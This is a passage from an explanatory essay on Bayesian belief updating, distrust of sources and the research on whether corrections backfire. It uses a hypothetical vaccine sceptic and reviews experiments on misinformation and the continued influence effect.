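Ruth might instead suspect that the agency is a mouthpiece that would call the vaccine safe whatever the facts. If she thinks this 30% likely, two reports lower her confidence to 87%, but further reports gradually raise it back towards 95%. Even a reliable agency should be wrong one time in ten, so a very long unbroken run of "safe" reports begins to suggest a mouthpiece. Ruth returns to her original confidence and resists anything more the agency says, because she has learned that its reports are no use to her.

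### A source that might be hostile

Now suppose that Ruth sees a 30% chance that the agency is reliable and a 70% chance that it is hostile, meaning that it tries to mislead and is wrong 90% of the time. She should then think a "safe" report is more likely if the vaccine is harmful (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.66) than if it is safe (0.34). If she follows Bayes' rule exactly, one true report raises her confidence in her false belief that the vaccine is harmful from 95% to 97%, and cuts her trust in the agency from 30% to 7%.

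More reports of the same kind won't help her. Her confidence levels off just below 98%. By then only two explanations are worth considering: the vaccine is harmful and the agency hostile, or the vaccine is safe and the agency reliable. Under both, the agency would say "safe" nine times out of ten, so further reports can't favour either one. Ruth therefore keeps the odds she gave them at the outset, 0.95 × 0.7 to 0.05 × 0.3, or about 44 to 1.

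The point at which reports begin to backfire is easy to find. Call the probability that the agency is reliable *t*. A "safe" report lowers Ruth's confidence if it is likelier when the vaccine is safe than when it is harmful:

0.9*t* + 0.1(1 − *t*) > 0.1*t* + 0.9(1 − *t*)

This simplifies to *t* > 0.5, so the report backfires when she thinks the agency is more likely to be hostile than reliable, whatever her opinion of the vaccine. Someone with the same suspicions about the agency who was only 10% sure of the harm would become 18% sure. If she also allows that the agency might be guessing, each report shifts her belief less, but it still backfires only when she thinks hostility is more likely than reliability.

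The agency's report will push Ruth away from its conclusion only if she expects the agency to be wrong more than half the time. She can suspect it of being careless, ignorant or in the pay of manufacturers without distrusting it that much. If she thought a hostile agency would be wrong only 60% of the time, she would have to be more than 80% sure the agency was hostile before its report backfired. Nguyen's cult leader, who gains from the criticism he predicts, would have to convince his followers of something just as extreme about outsiders.

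This Ruth treats the agency's statements as evidence for the opposite, so if it announced that the vaccine was harmful, she would have to become less sure of the harm, dropping from 95% to 91%. Nobody who reasons correctly can expect to become surer whichever way the evidence falls. A real opponent of the vaccine would probably quote the announcement rather than be reassured by it. That makes sense if she thinks the agency is a mouthpiece that would never have admitted the harm, but then its denials cannot strengthen her belief. She has made a mistake if both the denial and the admission make her surer.

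### What would make the trap permanent?

Even if Ruth suspects hostility, she can escape her distrust if she finds something she can check. Suppose the agency correctly forecasts a flu outbreak before it reports on the vaccine. Her trust rises from 30% to 79%, and the same "safe" report now lowers her confidence to 87%. Repeating the report endlessly would lower it only to 83%, because the same two explanations remain. But endless repetition would lower it to 35% after two correct forecasts, and to 6% after three.

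Another person can have the same effect. Ruth may have heard the agency so often that she is stuck near 98% confidence that the vaccine is unsafe. If a nurse she knows to be right 90% of the time then tells her it is safe, her confidence drops to 83%. Her trust in the agency also rises from 2% to 17%, although the nurse has not mentioned the agency.

Some people are better placed than others to use such checks. Horner and Onuchic (2026), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, model a judge who hears from an expert and a quack without knowing which is which. Judges whose own information is more precise are more likely to identify the expert and learn the truth. So hearing from competing sources can widen the gap between well-informed and poorly informed people.

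Ruth is trapped for good only if all these ways out are closed. She could suppose that a hostile agency tells the truth whenever she can check and lies only when she can't, as Mitchell might expect a clever manipulator to be kind. A correct flu forecast is then just as likely from a hostile agency as from a reliable one, so her trust stays at 30%. She would also have to never hear a contradiction from anyone she trusts and never find decisive evidence herself. The last condition is fairly realistic for a vaccine, since one family's experience is weak evidence about rare side effects. The condition about other people is close to an echo chamber, but a strict one in which nobody has a friend or relative outside.

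Lasting hostility of the required kind is less plausible. To be wrong nine times out of ten on yes-or-no questions, an agency would need to know the right answers. And if it knew that Ruth took everything it said backwards, it could mislead her by telling the truth. Once she realised this, she could no longer rely on reversing its reports and would do better to ignore them. Resistance of this sort, in which reports leave her beliefs unchanged, is much easier to sustain than self-reinforcement.

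This analysis covers only how Ruth changes her mind. Bayes' rule can't determine whether she was right to start by assigning a 70% chance to hostility, and Levy and Simion would disagree about that.

### Why shared evidence may not bring agreement

The statistician Leonard Savage argued in 1954 that anyone who follows Bayes' rule and does not rule out the truth at the start will eventually learn it, as long as the evidence is informative. People with different starting opinions should therefore converge if they see enough of the same evidence. But this assumes that they know how the evidence bears on the question, and often they have to work that out too.

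People who trust different sources can move apart on the same evidence, even if they reason correctly. Suppose Ruth and her sister both think there is a 50% chance that the vaccine is harmful. A midwife tells them it is, and the agency tells them it isn't. Ruth thinks the midwife is 80% likely to be reliable and the agency 40%, while her sister has these figures reversed. Both assume that an unreliable source guesses. Ruth's estimate rises to about 79%, and her sister's falls to about 21%. If they had heard only one of the two reports, both estimates would have moved in the same direction.

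Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, show that people can still disagree after seeing infinitely many signals. Two people watch an endless series of signals, each either *a* or *b*, that bear on two rival theories. If the first theory is true, the first person expects *a* to turn up almost exactly 70% of the time, and the second expects 71%. If the second theory is true, they expect 30% and 29%. Each also allows a tiny chance that the signals mean nothing. When *a* settles at 70%, the first person is convinced of the first theory. The second person expected 71% or 29%, so he concludes that the signals are meaningless and goes back to his original opinion. If one of them started out giving the first theory a one-third chance and the other gave it two thirds, they will finish at least a third apart.

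People do begin to doubt what evidence means when there is suspiciously much of it, so the second person is less pedantic than they may sound. In another of the paper's examples, a university president deciding on a promotion hears that a certain journal prints only exceptional work. She would be impressed if the candidate had published five papers there, but two thousand would make her wonder whether the journal is really that selective.

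Acemoglu and his co-authors also prove that lasting disagreement can arise however small the doubt about what the signals mean, though this depends on how people treat very unlikely frequencies. In a standard version of the model, agreement survives if the probabilities people assign to these frequencies shrink as fast as the tails of a bell curve, but fails if they shrink more slowly. Even then, if the doubt is small enough, the two people's beliefs come close together and stay close for a long time before diverging. People see only finitely many signals, so this long period of near agreement may matter more to them than the eventual disagreement. The result is relevant to Ruth mainly because it shows why repetition cannot help her in the hostile case, where she and her doctor can agree forever about what the agency will say next and still disagree about what it means.

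### Distrusting people because they disagree

In these examples Ruth began with an opinion of the agency and revised it by the rules. A simpler habit is to trust people less the further their beliefs are from one's own. In *Scientific Polarization*, O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) ask what this habit would do to a community of honest researchers. Their example is the dispute over chronic Lyme disease. Most physicians doubt that the infection persists after a short course of antibiotics, while others prescribe much longer courses to patients who are still ill. Both camps want to help and read the same articles, but the first regards the second as quacks, and the second thinks the first is swayed by industry.

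The model has between two and twenty scientists, who choose between two options, such as a familiar treatment that works half the time and a new one that works more often. A scientist who thinks the new treatment is better tries it repeatedly, and everyone sees the results. The scientists fully trust their own results but discount a colleague's more the further his beliefs are from theirs. In most versions, they ignore his results beyond a certain distance.

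With no discounting, every simulated community reached a consensus, usually the right one. When the scientists discounted and ignored one another's results, 50% of runs across all settings ended in a permanent split, 40% ended in agreement on the better treatment, and 10% ended in agreement on the worse one. O'Connor and Weatherall warn against taking these percentages too seriously, since they depend on the settings chosen.

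Beliefs can move further apart even while everyone is learning. In one example, two scientists are 60% and 30% confident in the new treatment. The first tries it and gets good results, which raise their confidence to 88% and 45%. Both have moved towards the truth, but they are now 43 points apart instead of 30, so the sceptic discounts the next batch of results more heavily. In a more extreme version, scientists treat results from people whose beliefs are far enough from their own as evidence for the opposite conclusion. This drives the sceptics' confidence below 1%, and it becomes less and less likely to recover.

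The split becomes permanent only if the sceptics completely ignore colleagues beyond some distance. When the scientists discounted distant colleagues heavily but never ignored them, they always agreed in the end, although it took two or three times as long. The sceptics must also stop collecting evidence of their own. In the model they do, because a scientist who prefers the familiar treatment never tries the new one. This is plausible for Ruth, who won't vaccinate her children and so won't see that vaccination leaves them unharmed.

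Some evidence suggests that people base trust on agreement. In a study described by the UCI School of Social Ecology, agreement about abortion affected trust in an expert more than twice as much as credentials did. Participants trusted a mechanical engineer who shared their views on abortion as much as a medical doctor whose views they didn't know. This is a large effect, but it doesn't show that participants gave the doctor's opinion no weight at all, which a permanent split would require.

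O'Connor and Weatherall call the habit justifiable but stop short of calling it rational. Like Begby's way of identifying anti-peers, it involves judging people by their conclusions. Ignoring people can be useful when some of them are out to deceive, as the tobacco industry's research committee was. But scientists could instead be wary of sources whose results keep differing from those of most other sources, which need not split the community. For the Lyme dispute, O'Connor and Weatherall suggest a review by neutral researchers, whose beliefs would be closer to each camp's than the camps' are to each other.

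### Counting the same evidence twice

A small mistake can turn even the harmless case, in which the agency might be guessing, into a trap. Hsiaw and Cheng, in *Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement*, call the mistake pre-screening. A person uses an expert's statements to judge the expert's credibility, then uses the same statements again to decide what to believe.

The first "safe" report should lower Ruth's confidence from 95% to 84%. Suppose she first lowers her trust in the agency to 40% because she finds the report implausible, and then uses that lower trust to weigh the same report. Her confidence falls only to 91%, because she has counted the report's implausibility against it twice. If she does this with every report, carrying forward only her latest confidence and trust, five reports leave her with 86% confidence and 2% trust. Without the mistake, she would have 30%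 confidence and 69% trust. Her confidence never falls below 85%, however many reports she hears. In an earlier draft of their paper, Hsiaw and Cheng say that first impressions of credibility have lasting effects and that too little trust is hard to undo.

A related mistake can affect what people think they have seen. Some bloggers use the term "trapped prior" for an expectation so strong that its holder perceives contrary experiences as confirming it. A "prior" is an opinion held before new evidence comes in. For example, a man terrified of dogs might mistake a friendly spaniel's bounding approach for an attack and go home more afraid. Strong fear may make this worse by leaving him little attention for what the dog is doing.

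Mitchell's quarrel with Sabien can show where the error lies. Suppose Mitchell is 80% sure that Sabien is malicious, which is odds of 4 to 1, and Sabien makes an ambiguous remark, one that a clumsy man and a malicious man are equally likely to make. The likelihood ratio is 1, so Mitchell should stay at 80%. He may reasonably think the remark was probably hostile, given what he already believes. But if he then treats "he made a hostile remark" as a new fact, and thinks a malicious man is four times as likely to make one, his odds rise to 16 to 1. A second ambiguous remark, treated the same way, raises them to 64 to 1, or about 98%. All of his extra confidence comes from counting his own suspicion again with each remark.

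The trapped prior is a hypothesis about how minds work, and it is unclear how often they work this way. Overwhelming evidence could probably still change such a prior, so it is "trapped" only relative to the amount of evidence an ordinary person is likely to meet.

### Why getting out can take more than getting in

Biased perception can also make a belief harder to give up than it was to adopt. In *Belief traps*, Scheffer, Borsboom and colleagues (2022) describe a loop in which a person's belief depends on how she perceives the evidence, and what she already believes biases that perception.

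A simplified example with made-up numbers shows how the loop works. The evidence about the vaccine has a score, which is positive if it points to harm and negative if it points to safety. Ruth believes the vaccine is harmful if the score seems to her to be above zero, and disbelieves it if the score seems to be below zero. Once she believes, the score looks 3 points higher to her than it is, and if she disbelieves, it looks 3 points lower. She starts undecided, with the score at zero, and reads an alarming story worth 1 point. She now believes, so the score looks like 4 to her. If the newspaper retracts the story, the true score goes back to zero, but it looks like 3 to her and she goes on believing. A rise of 1 point convinced her, but the true score has to fall more than 4 points from there, to below −3, before she changes her mind.

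Scientists call this lag hysteresis. Between −3 and 3, two people with the same evidence can hold stable but opposite beliefs, depending on where they started. Near the edge of that range, a conversation with one unconvinced friend may be enough to reverse a belief.

The trap requires both black-and-white thinking, in which a little evidence swings a person from firm disbelief to firm belief, and confirmation bias, the tendency to see evidence as supporting what one already believes, to be strong enough. If both are weak, a slight rise in belief biases a person's reading of the evidence too little to sustain itself, and belief rises and falls smoothly with the evidence. Scheffer and colleagues call their model a very crude simplification, and nobody can measure a real person's evidence on a scale like the one above. Someone who reasons correctly would not fall into this trap, because letting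 belief bias one's reading of the evidence is a form of double counting.

It is not permanent either. The model has a tipping point at each end, and enough evidence will carry a believer past the one that keeps her in her current view. The lag then favours the new view. If the score drops below −3 and Ruth changes her mind, another alarming story worth 1 point will not bring her back. That would take a score above 3.

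## Do corrections make false beliefs stronger?

If Ruth thinks the health agency is more likely to be wrong than right, she can reason correctly and still grow surer that the vaccine is harmful when the agency calls it safe. Someone who reasons less carefully might become surer more easily, for example because a correction annoys her and she starts thinking of arguments against it. Researchers call it the backfire effect when a correction leaves people more convinced of a false claim than they would have been without it. In the 2010s many researchers and journalists thought this was common, which would have been strong evidence that belief systems reinforce themselves. Larger experiments have since found that corrections usually move people towards the truth, even when they dislike what they read.

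### Weapons in Iraq

Two American political scientists, Nyhan and Reifler (2010), named the effect in *When Corrections Fail*. In autumn 2005, they had 130 students at a Catholic university in the Midwest read a mock news story about a campaign speech in which President Bush defended the Iraq war by citing the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. Some students, chosen at random, read a version with an extra paragraph explaining that a CIA report had found no stockpiles of illicit weapons and no programme to make them. All the students then rated how far they agreed that Iraq had possessed such weapons but Saddam had hidden or destroyed them just before American troops arrived.

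Among conservatives, 64% of those who had read the correction agreed with this statement, compared with 32% of those who had not. Among everyone else, the figures were 13% and 22%. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant, but the experiment included only 33 conservatives, so the increase from 32% to 64% amounts to four or five students.

Nyhan and Reifler doubted that distrust of the press could explain the result, since people who distrust a newspaper should ignore its correction, not believe the false claim more strongly. They suggested that conservatives had mentally argued against the correction and ended up with more arguments for their own view.

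The wording may also have contributed. The correction mentioned that Saddam had decided in the 1990s to destroy his known chemical weapons, and the statement that students rated said, in effect, that he had hidden or destroyed weapons just before the invasion. A hasty reader who already believed in the weapons could have taken the correction as support for the statement.

In spring 2006, Nyhan and Reifler repeated the Iraq experiment as part of a second study with 197 students. They shortened the correction, removing its mention of the destruction of weapons, and the question no longer referred to weapons being hidden or destroyed. This time the correction made conservatives less likely to believe that Iraq had the weapons. They then looked at the students who considered Iraq the country's most important problem. The correction did not work on the conservatives in this group, but only eight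 people in it were right of centre.

The same students read about two other political claims. When they read Bush's claim that his tax cuts had increased government revenue, a correction raised agreement among conservatives from 36% to 67%, a second backfire, in a group of 60. They also read the claim by Democratic politicians that Bush had banned stem cell research, when he had only limited federal funding for it. This correction worked on conservatives and centrists but made no clear difference to liberals, who resisted it without backfiring. A further experiment, on a claim from a Michael Moore film about the war in Afghanistan, found nothing notable. The backfire effect therefore appeared in two of the five tests in the paper that made it famous.

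### Fifty-two other issues

Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter set out to learn which issues made corrections backfire among liberals and which did so among conservatives. Their 2016 paper, *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, reports five experiments covering 52 issues, with more than 10,100 participants. Participants read misleading statements by politicians of both parties, with or without a correction. In one such statement, Hillary Clinton spoke of an epidemic of gun violence, although gun violence had roughly halved in twenty years.

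None of the 52 corrections backfired. *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), a post on the psychology blog Mind Hacks, reports that corrections clearly improved liberals' beliefs on 85% of issues, moderates' on 96%, and conservatives' on 83%. Beliefs on the remaining issues did not clearly improve, so some resistance remained. People also more readily accepted corrections that embarrassed the opposing political side.

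An earlier version of the study, which covered 36 issues, had found one backfire, again on Iraq's weapons. In an interview with the journalism institute Poynter (2016), Wood said that he and Porter could reproduce it with a convoluted question but not with a simpler one. He thought backfires were very rare. Porter suggested that the Iraq war might have been unusually provocative, in which case the original finding would be real but we could learn little from it about other subjects.

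The two teams then jointly studied corrections of Donald Trump during the 2016 presidential campaign, when partisan feeling was high. For *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously*, Nyhan, Porter and colleagues surveyed about 4,200 people in two samples. Trump had described rising crime in his Republican convention speech, and the correction cited official figures showing that violent crime had fallen steeply since the early 1990s. In one version, his campaign chairman, Paul Manafort, then rejected the figures. In another, Manafort also said the FBI could not be trusted because it had not recommended charges against Clinton.

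On a five-point scale, where higher numbers meant that crime had gone up, Trump's supporters in one of the samples averaged 4.17 after reading his claim alone and 3.31 when they also read the correction. Manafort's rejection of the figures reduced the correction's effect but didn't eliminate it, and the average was 3.65 after his attack on the FBI. Trump's supporters liked him as much as before. A second experiment, on the night of a presidential debate, corrected his suggestion that Michigan and Ohio were losing jobs. His supporters' beliefs again became more accurate, by at least as much as those of Clinton's supporters. They were somewhat less likely to think he had won the debate, but five days later they were no less likely to say they would vote for him.

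Changing someone's mind about a fact may therefore do little to change their related loyalties. Wood and Porter found that people who accepted a correction did not change which policies they wanted either. This can be rational, because few people choose a president because of one crime statistic. But it means that someone in a self-sealing belief system could concede one point after another and stay in it, much as a Zande could decide that one witch doctor was a fraud and still trust the others.

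### Disliking the evidence

Backfire is easy to confuse with biased assimilation, the much better established tendency to judge evidence more favorably when one likes its conclusion. In a 1979 experiment, the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited students who supported or opposed the death penalty. All of them read about two studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters crime and the other suggesting that it does not. Students on each side thought the study that supported their own view was the better one. By the end, both sides also said that their views had become more extreme.

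The second finding is much weaker than the first, because the students were reporting on their own change of mind. A student might put her confidence at 90% before reading a study and 88% afterwards, and still say that the study had made her surer than ever, because she remembers how bad she thought the study was. Measuring her confidence before and after would show the drop. The experiment also gave every student the same mixed evidence, so there was no comparison group that saw different evidence.

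*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2018) updated the old materials and added the missing comparisons. The study recruited 683 people with clear views on the death penalty, measured those views in advance, and gave each person two reports. Some people read two reports that the death penalty reduces crime, some read two that it increases crime, and others read mixed or inconclusive findings. On a seven-point scale of belief in deterrence, the first group ended up about one point higher than the second. The gap was almost the same for supporters and opponents of the death penalty. Attitudes to the death penalty itself moved less, by about 0.7 points among supporters and 0.2 among opponents, but neither side moved in the opposite direction to the evidence.

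Guess and Coppock also ran an experiment with videos about the minimum wage, and one on gun control with a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans. The gun control experiment took place within two weeks of a mass shooting in Orlando, when people might have been especially unwilling to listen. Most participants hardly changed their views on specific gun policies, whatever they read. But people who favoured stricter laws became about eight percentage points less likely to support them after seeing evidence that such laws don't work. Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimates were in the direction of the evidence, though only 11 were statistically significant.

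Biased assimilation and persuasion can happen in the same person. Trump's supporters rated the news story about crime as less accurate and less fair when it included the correction. They also trusted the official crime figures less, rating them 2.7 out of 4 instead of 3.0, even though they had just changed their minds in response to those figures. Someone who watches a believer criticize a correction may easily miss a small shift in belief and conclude that the correction had no effect or made things worse.

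The best-known result in the other direction comes from a Twitter experiment that the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues published in 2018. They paid Republicans and Democrats to spend a month following an automated account that shared messages from politicians and commentators on the opposing side. Republicans who followed the liberal account became more conservative than Republicans in a comparison group. Democrats who followed the conservative account became slightly more liberal, but the change was too small to rule out chance.

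Bail and colleagues measured people's views before and after and had a control group, so their result can't be dismissed as just what people said about themselves. But they tested exposure to opposing opinion rather than correction. Participants received daily partisan messages from people they had reason to see as opponents, and the study measured their general political position, not their belief in a particular false claim. A Republican could accept every fact in those messages and still finish the month more irritated with liberals. This is closer to Sabien's quarrel with Mitchell than to Ruth reading a leaflet. It suggests that hostile contact can push people apart even if corrections don't.

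### Does repeating a myth spread it?

Some researchers have worried that a correction might backfire by making the myth more familiar, and so more believable, even when anger and loyalty play no part. People tend to believe statements they have met before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Suppose a leaflet tells Ruth's sister that the vaccine does not cause seizures. A month later, she may remember reading about the vaccine and seizures but forget the "not".

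The evidence that corrections strengthen false beliefs was always thin. *Searching for the Backfire Effect* (Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer, 2020) traces the idea to an unpublished manuscript, in which people who had read a leaflet of myths and facts about the flu vaccine liked vaccination less than people who had not. Other researchers failed to reproduce this result. A meta-analysis of ten studies found that corrections worked about equally well whether or not they repeated the myth. Several later experiments suggest that repeating the myth helps, perhaps because people notice the contradiction when they see the myth and the correction together.

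The risk of a backfire should be greatest when people have never heard the myth, since the correction introduces it to them. Ecker et al. (2020) tested this in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences*. Their first experiment found a small backfire among people who saw only the correction and answered questions a week later. They then repeated the experiment, with some participants answering immediately and others after a week, and found substantial evidence against the effect across the whole series. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* reports another failed attempt to reproduce a backfire, this time from myths and facts about vaccines, with several questions per topic and a second test after a week.

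A correction might still mislead people if they see no reason for it. If a restaurant puts up a sign saying that its soup contains no rat, customers will wonder why it needed one. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* considers whether such oddness explains an earlier experiment in which corrections backfired on students who had not seen the original claim. The explanation is plausible but unproven, because nobody varied how odd the corrections were. Even if it is right, the students were drawing inferences from a strange denial, which has little to do with a belief that grows stronger when people see evidence against it.

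### How chance can look like backfire

Backfire is rare, but several research teams have reported it. Swire-Thompson and her co-authors think much of the explanation is how researchers measured beliefs. Many studies relied on a single question. People don't answer a question exactly the same way each time, especially when it is confusing or they have never thought about the subject, and one stray answer matters more when there are no others to balance it. In the studies that Swire-Thompson and her co-authors reviewed, 37% of single-question measures showed a backfire, compared with 8% of measures that combined several questions.

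Random variation in people's answers can make a successful correction look harmful. Suppose a man usually rates his belief in a claim at about 5 out of 10, but he misreads the question and answers 3. A correction then lowers his belief to 4, and this time he answers accurately. His measured belief has risen from 3 to 4, although the correction reduced his actual belief. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. People who give an unusually low answer once tend to give a higher one next time, even without a correction. Researchers can account for this with a control group that answers twice without reading a correction. People in that group who first answered 3 by mistake would go back up to about 5, and comparing the two groups would show that the correction helped.

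A vaccine study with 315 adults shows how misleading an apparent backfire can be. The participants who were most opposed to vaccines at the start were the most receptive to the information they received. The apparent backfire came from those who had been most in favour of vaccines. They started at the top of the scale, with little room to move except down, and the researchers attributed the effect to regression to the mean.

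Regression to the mean cannot explain Nyhan and Reifler's result about Iraq, because they asked each student only once and compared randomly assigned groups. The problem was that they relied on a single complicated question and had very few conservatives. With so few, a handful of people with unusually firm views can end up in the same group by chance.

Nearly all the backfires that researchers have attributed to people's political or moral outlook occurred in a subgroup of the sample, and the subgroup varied between studies. In one study it was Republicans with a strong interest in politics, and in another it was well-informed supporters of Sarah Palin. If a correction has no effect on anyone and a researcher checks twenty separate subgroups using the usual 5% threshold for significance, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will seem to backfire. A backfire in a subgroup that the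 researcher named beforehand is therefore much better evidence than one found by searching the data.

Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022) tested these suspicions in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*. In two experiments, with 388 and 532 participants, people rated 21 false claims from 0 to 10 and rated them again three weeks later. The claims ranged from the causes of the gender pay gap to whether Marmite, a British yeast spread, is made of meat. About half the participants read corrections after their first ratings.

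Corrections appeared to backfire in about 13% of cases in the first experiment, with belief in the claim rising by two points or more, but belief rose that much in 24% of cases without a correction. The second experiment gave similar figures, and no claim in either experiment backfired significantly more often than belief in it rose in the control group. Apparent backfires were most common for claims on which people's answers were least steady without a correction. This unsteadiness accounted for 37% of the differences in backfire rates between claims in the first experiment and 53% in the second. Claims that people considered important or had believed strongly were no more likely to backfire, although the theory of a threatened worldview predicts that they would be.

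### Who might still become surer?

There is strong evidence that corrections reduce false belief on average, but it cannot rule out that some people come to hold the false belief more strongly. As Guess and Coppock explain, no experiment can observe the same person both with and without a correction, so researchers compare averages. If a correction lowered the confidence of 95 people by 5 points each and raised that of another five by 20, the average would still fall by almost 4 points. One clue that a correction had backfired for some people would be a wider spread in people's answers. Guess and Coppock found no such widening on gun control and no reliable sign of it on the death penalty. They found some on the minimum wage, but it could also mean that some people were more persuadable than others.

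Ordinary party loyalty does not seem to be enough to make corrections backfire. *Processing political misinformation* reports two experiments on false claims, including some by Trump, in which belief stayed below its starting level after a correction. The claim that fraud decided the 2020 presidential election is a harder test, because Trump kept repeating it and many of his supporters had reason to associate corrections with a hostile press. Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues found that even his supporters changed their views about fraud after seeing randomly assigned fact-checks.

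Vaccines are a more doubtful case. Guess and Coppock mention two experiments by Nyhan and others, published in 2014 and 2015, in which correcting a myth made the participants who were most wary of vaccines less willing to have one. Another researcher later repeated the second experiment with the same questions and found no backfire. Even if a correction does harm by making people less willing to be vaccinated, it may not strengthen their belief in the myth. Ruth could accept that the vaccine does not cause one disease, but feel pressured by the doctor and put off the appointment.

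Attempts to protect people from misinformation in advance can also have unwanted effects. In *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, short videos about manipulative techniques made some viewers worse at recognising honest content and more willing to share certain manipulative posts. These effects were mostly small and depended on the setting. They are a good reason to test warnings before using them widely, but they are not evidence that contradicting a false claim makes people surer of it.

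The best remaining candidates for a backfire are people who regard the source of a correction as an enemy, such as the followers of Nguyen's imaginary cult leader or the members of a forum like the one that called Edgar Welch an actor. Swire-Thompson and colleagues did not seek out committed conspiracy theorists, and note that most studies reporting a backfire had not done so either. Committed members of a closed group are few and may not want to answer questions from a university, so an ordinary survey could easily include too few of them to detect a backfire. To test for one, researchers would have to recruit these people deliberately, ask several questions about each belief, and correct only a randomly chosen half of the participants. Who makes the correction would also matter. A paragraph in a survey is a mild challenge, and Ruth might react differently to a brother-in-law who brings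 up the vaccine at dinner every Christmas.

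## Do people reject corrections because they distrust the source?

Ruth might accept a fact about the vaccine from a brother-in-law she thinks is honest, but dismiss the same fact from an agency she thinks is hiding something. Psychologists have tested this by giving people similar corrections from different sources. Distrust weakened the correction in most of these experiments and seemed to cancel its effect in some. There is much less evidence that corrections from distrusted sources strengthen the belief they were meant to correct.

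### Honesty and expertise

In 2010 the psychologists Jimmeka Guillory and Lisa Geraci gave people a report that made a claim and later withdrew it, then asked them why they thought it had been withdrawn. Most thought someone was correcting a mistake. A sizeable minority suspected a cover-up, and they were more likely to keep relying on the claim in their reasoning. Their distrust may have led them to reject the correction, but someone who still believes a claim also has reason to suspect whoever withdraws it.

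In their 2013 experiments, Guillory and Geraci avoided this problem by choosing the source of the correction themselves. Participants read that someone had seen a politician take a bribe, and then read a denial. The denial worked better when it came from a credible person. When the researchers varied the source's honesty and expertise separately, only honesty made a difference.

Their idea of expertise was odd, as Ecker and Antonio (2021) point out in *Can you believe it?* One "expert" was the campaign manager of the accused politician, and one "non-expert" was the wife of his rival. The two differ in how much they might have seen, but neither has any special skill, and both have a reason to lie.

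Ecker and Antonio therefore wrote new stories. In one, a report blames a mining company for killing fish in a river, and a named man then denies that the mine caused any contamination. A separate group had rated the honesty and expertise of people who might issue the denial, such as a water department biologist or an employee of the mine. In the main experiment, 53 Australian students read several such stories and ten minutes later answered questions such as whether the company should pay a fine. Their answers gave a score from 0 to 10 for how much they still relied on the accusation.

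Students who read no denial scored 5.3 on average. Denials from someone who seemed dishonest had no detectable effect, with average scores of 5.0 if he was not an expert and 5.2 if he was. Denials from people who seemed honest lowered the average to about 4.4, whether or not they were experts. Honesty accounted for 14% of the variation in scores that other factors in the analysis didn't explain (partial eta squared = 0.14). Psychologists usually call that a large effect, but it amounts to about three quarters of a point on the scale.

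The second experiment, with 68 students, did not repeat this result. Students scored 3.1 if they never read the accusation and 4.9 if they read it without a denial. Those who also read a denial scored 5.2 if it came from a trustworthy person and 5.9 if it did not. Neither denial helped, and the gap between the two could easily be chance. The students had to rate the credibility of every message as they read it, and Ecker and Antonio suspect this made them unusually sceptical, particularly of the denials. *Vaccination against misinformation* also found that trustworthy people were no better than experts at correcting a claim. A 2020 meta-analysis by Walter and Tukachinsky found that the source of the original claim mattered a good deal, but found no significant effect of who withdrew it.

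Distrust can't be the only reason corrections fail. In Ecker and Antonio's second experiment, 23 students gave the trustworthy person's denial the highest possible credibility rating but still averaged 4.8, well above the 3.1 of students who had never read the accusation. This is the continued influence effect, in which people keep reasoning from misinformation after reading and remembering its retraction.

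When people learn about a source also matters. Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, gave 435 people in Britain a similar story about dead fish. In it, one person blamed a drug company and another cleared it. Each was described as either a journalist with a record of accuracy or a blogger with a record of error. Among participants who learned this just before reading each statement, the credibility of both speakers affected beliefs 45 minutes later (partial eta squared was 0.14 for the accuser and 0.12 for the person who cleared the company). Other participants learned who the speakers were only after reading each statement and answering questions about it, and credibility made no difference to their later answers. If this applies outside the laboratory, Ruth's distrust of the agency would matter less when she read its leaflet before noticing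 who had printed it.

Before readers learned anything about the accuser beyond his name, they believed him about as much as other readers believed the reliable journalist. People may therefore believe a false story at first even when they don't know its source, whereas the correction may come from an agency they already distrust.

### Is it reasonable to ignore a dubious denial?

Suppose someone is 50% sure that a politician took a bribe. An accuser who is right 80% of the time raises this to 80%. If an equally reliable person denies it, confidence should return to 50%. If the person denying it is right only 60% of the time, confidence should fall only to 73%. If the denial comes from a campaign manager who would deny the bribe whether or not it happened, confidence should stay at 80%. To an experimenter who knows that the accusation is false, people in the last two cases will seem to be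 unreasonably holding on to misinformation, although they have reasoned correctly from what they were told.

*The rational continued influence of misinformation* (Desai, Madsen and Pilditch, 2020) argues that, under certain assumptions, it can be rational to go on partly believing a retracted claim. In a test of 101 people, participants on average accepted those assumptions. They also trusted sources less when the sources contradicted each other, as Bayes' rule requires. But very few individuals managed the full Bayesian calculation. People may therefore have good reasons to discount a dubious retraction but still discount it by the wrong amount.

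*Belief updating in the face of misinformation* (Greta Sanna and David Lagnado, 2025) reports four experiments on the same question. In one, a fictional candidate is accused of bribery, and one of six sources then clears him. Participants tended to stop believing the accusation if the source was, for example, a prosecutor or a government report, and to keep believing it if the source was a celebrity or a satirical news channel. A celebrity might know less than a prosecutor as well as being less trustworthy, so in another experiment every source was a prosecutor. Some had good reputations, while others had no experience and a record of misconduct. Only the reputable prosecutors changed participants' minds.

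In *The Role of Worldview Congruence in Misinformation Correction*, Sanna, Pilditch and Lagnado made the story of Henry Light, an invented politician, more political by giving him a party and recruiting 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans. One prosecutor accused him of bribery and another denied the charge. The accusation raised belief in the bribe by about eight points out of 100, and the denial brought it back to roughly where it had started, whichever party he belonged to. This is encouraging, but people have little reason to care about an invented politician, so the study is a weak test of party loyalty. The accusation also had not persuaded people very much.

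### Denials from an unlikely source

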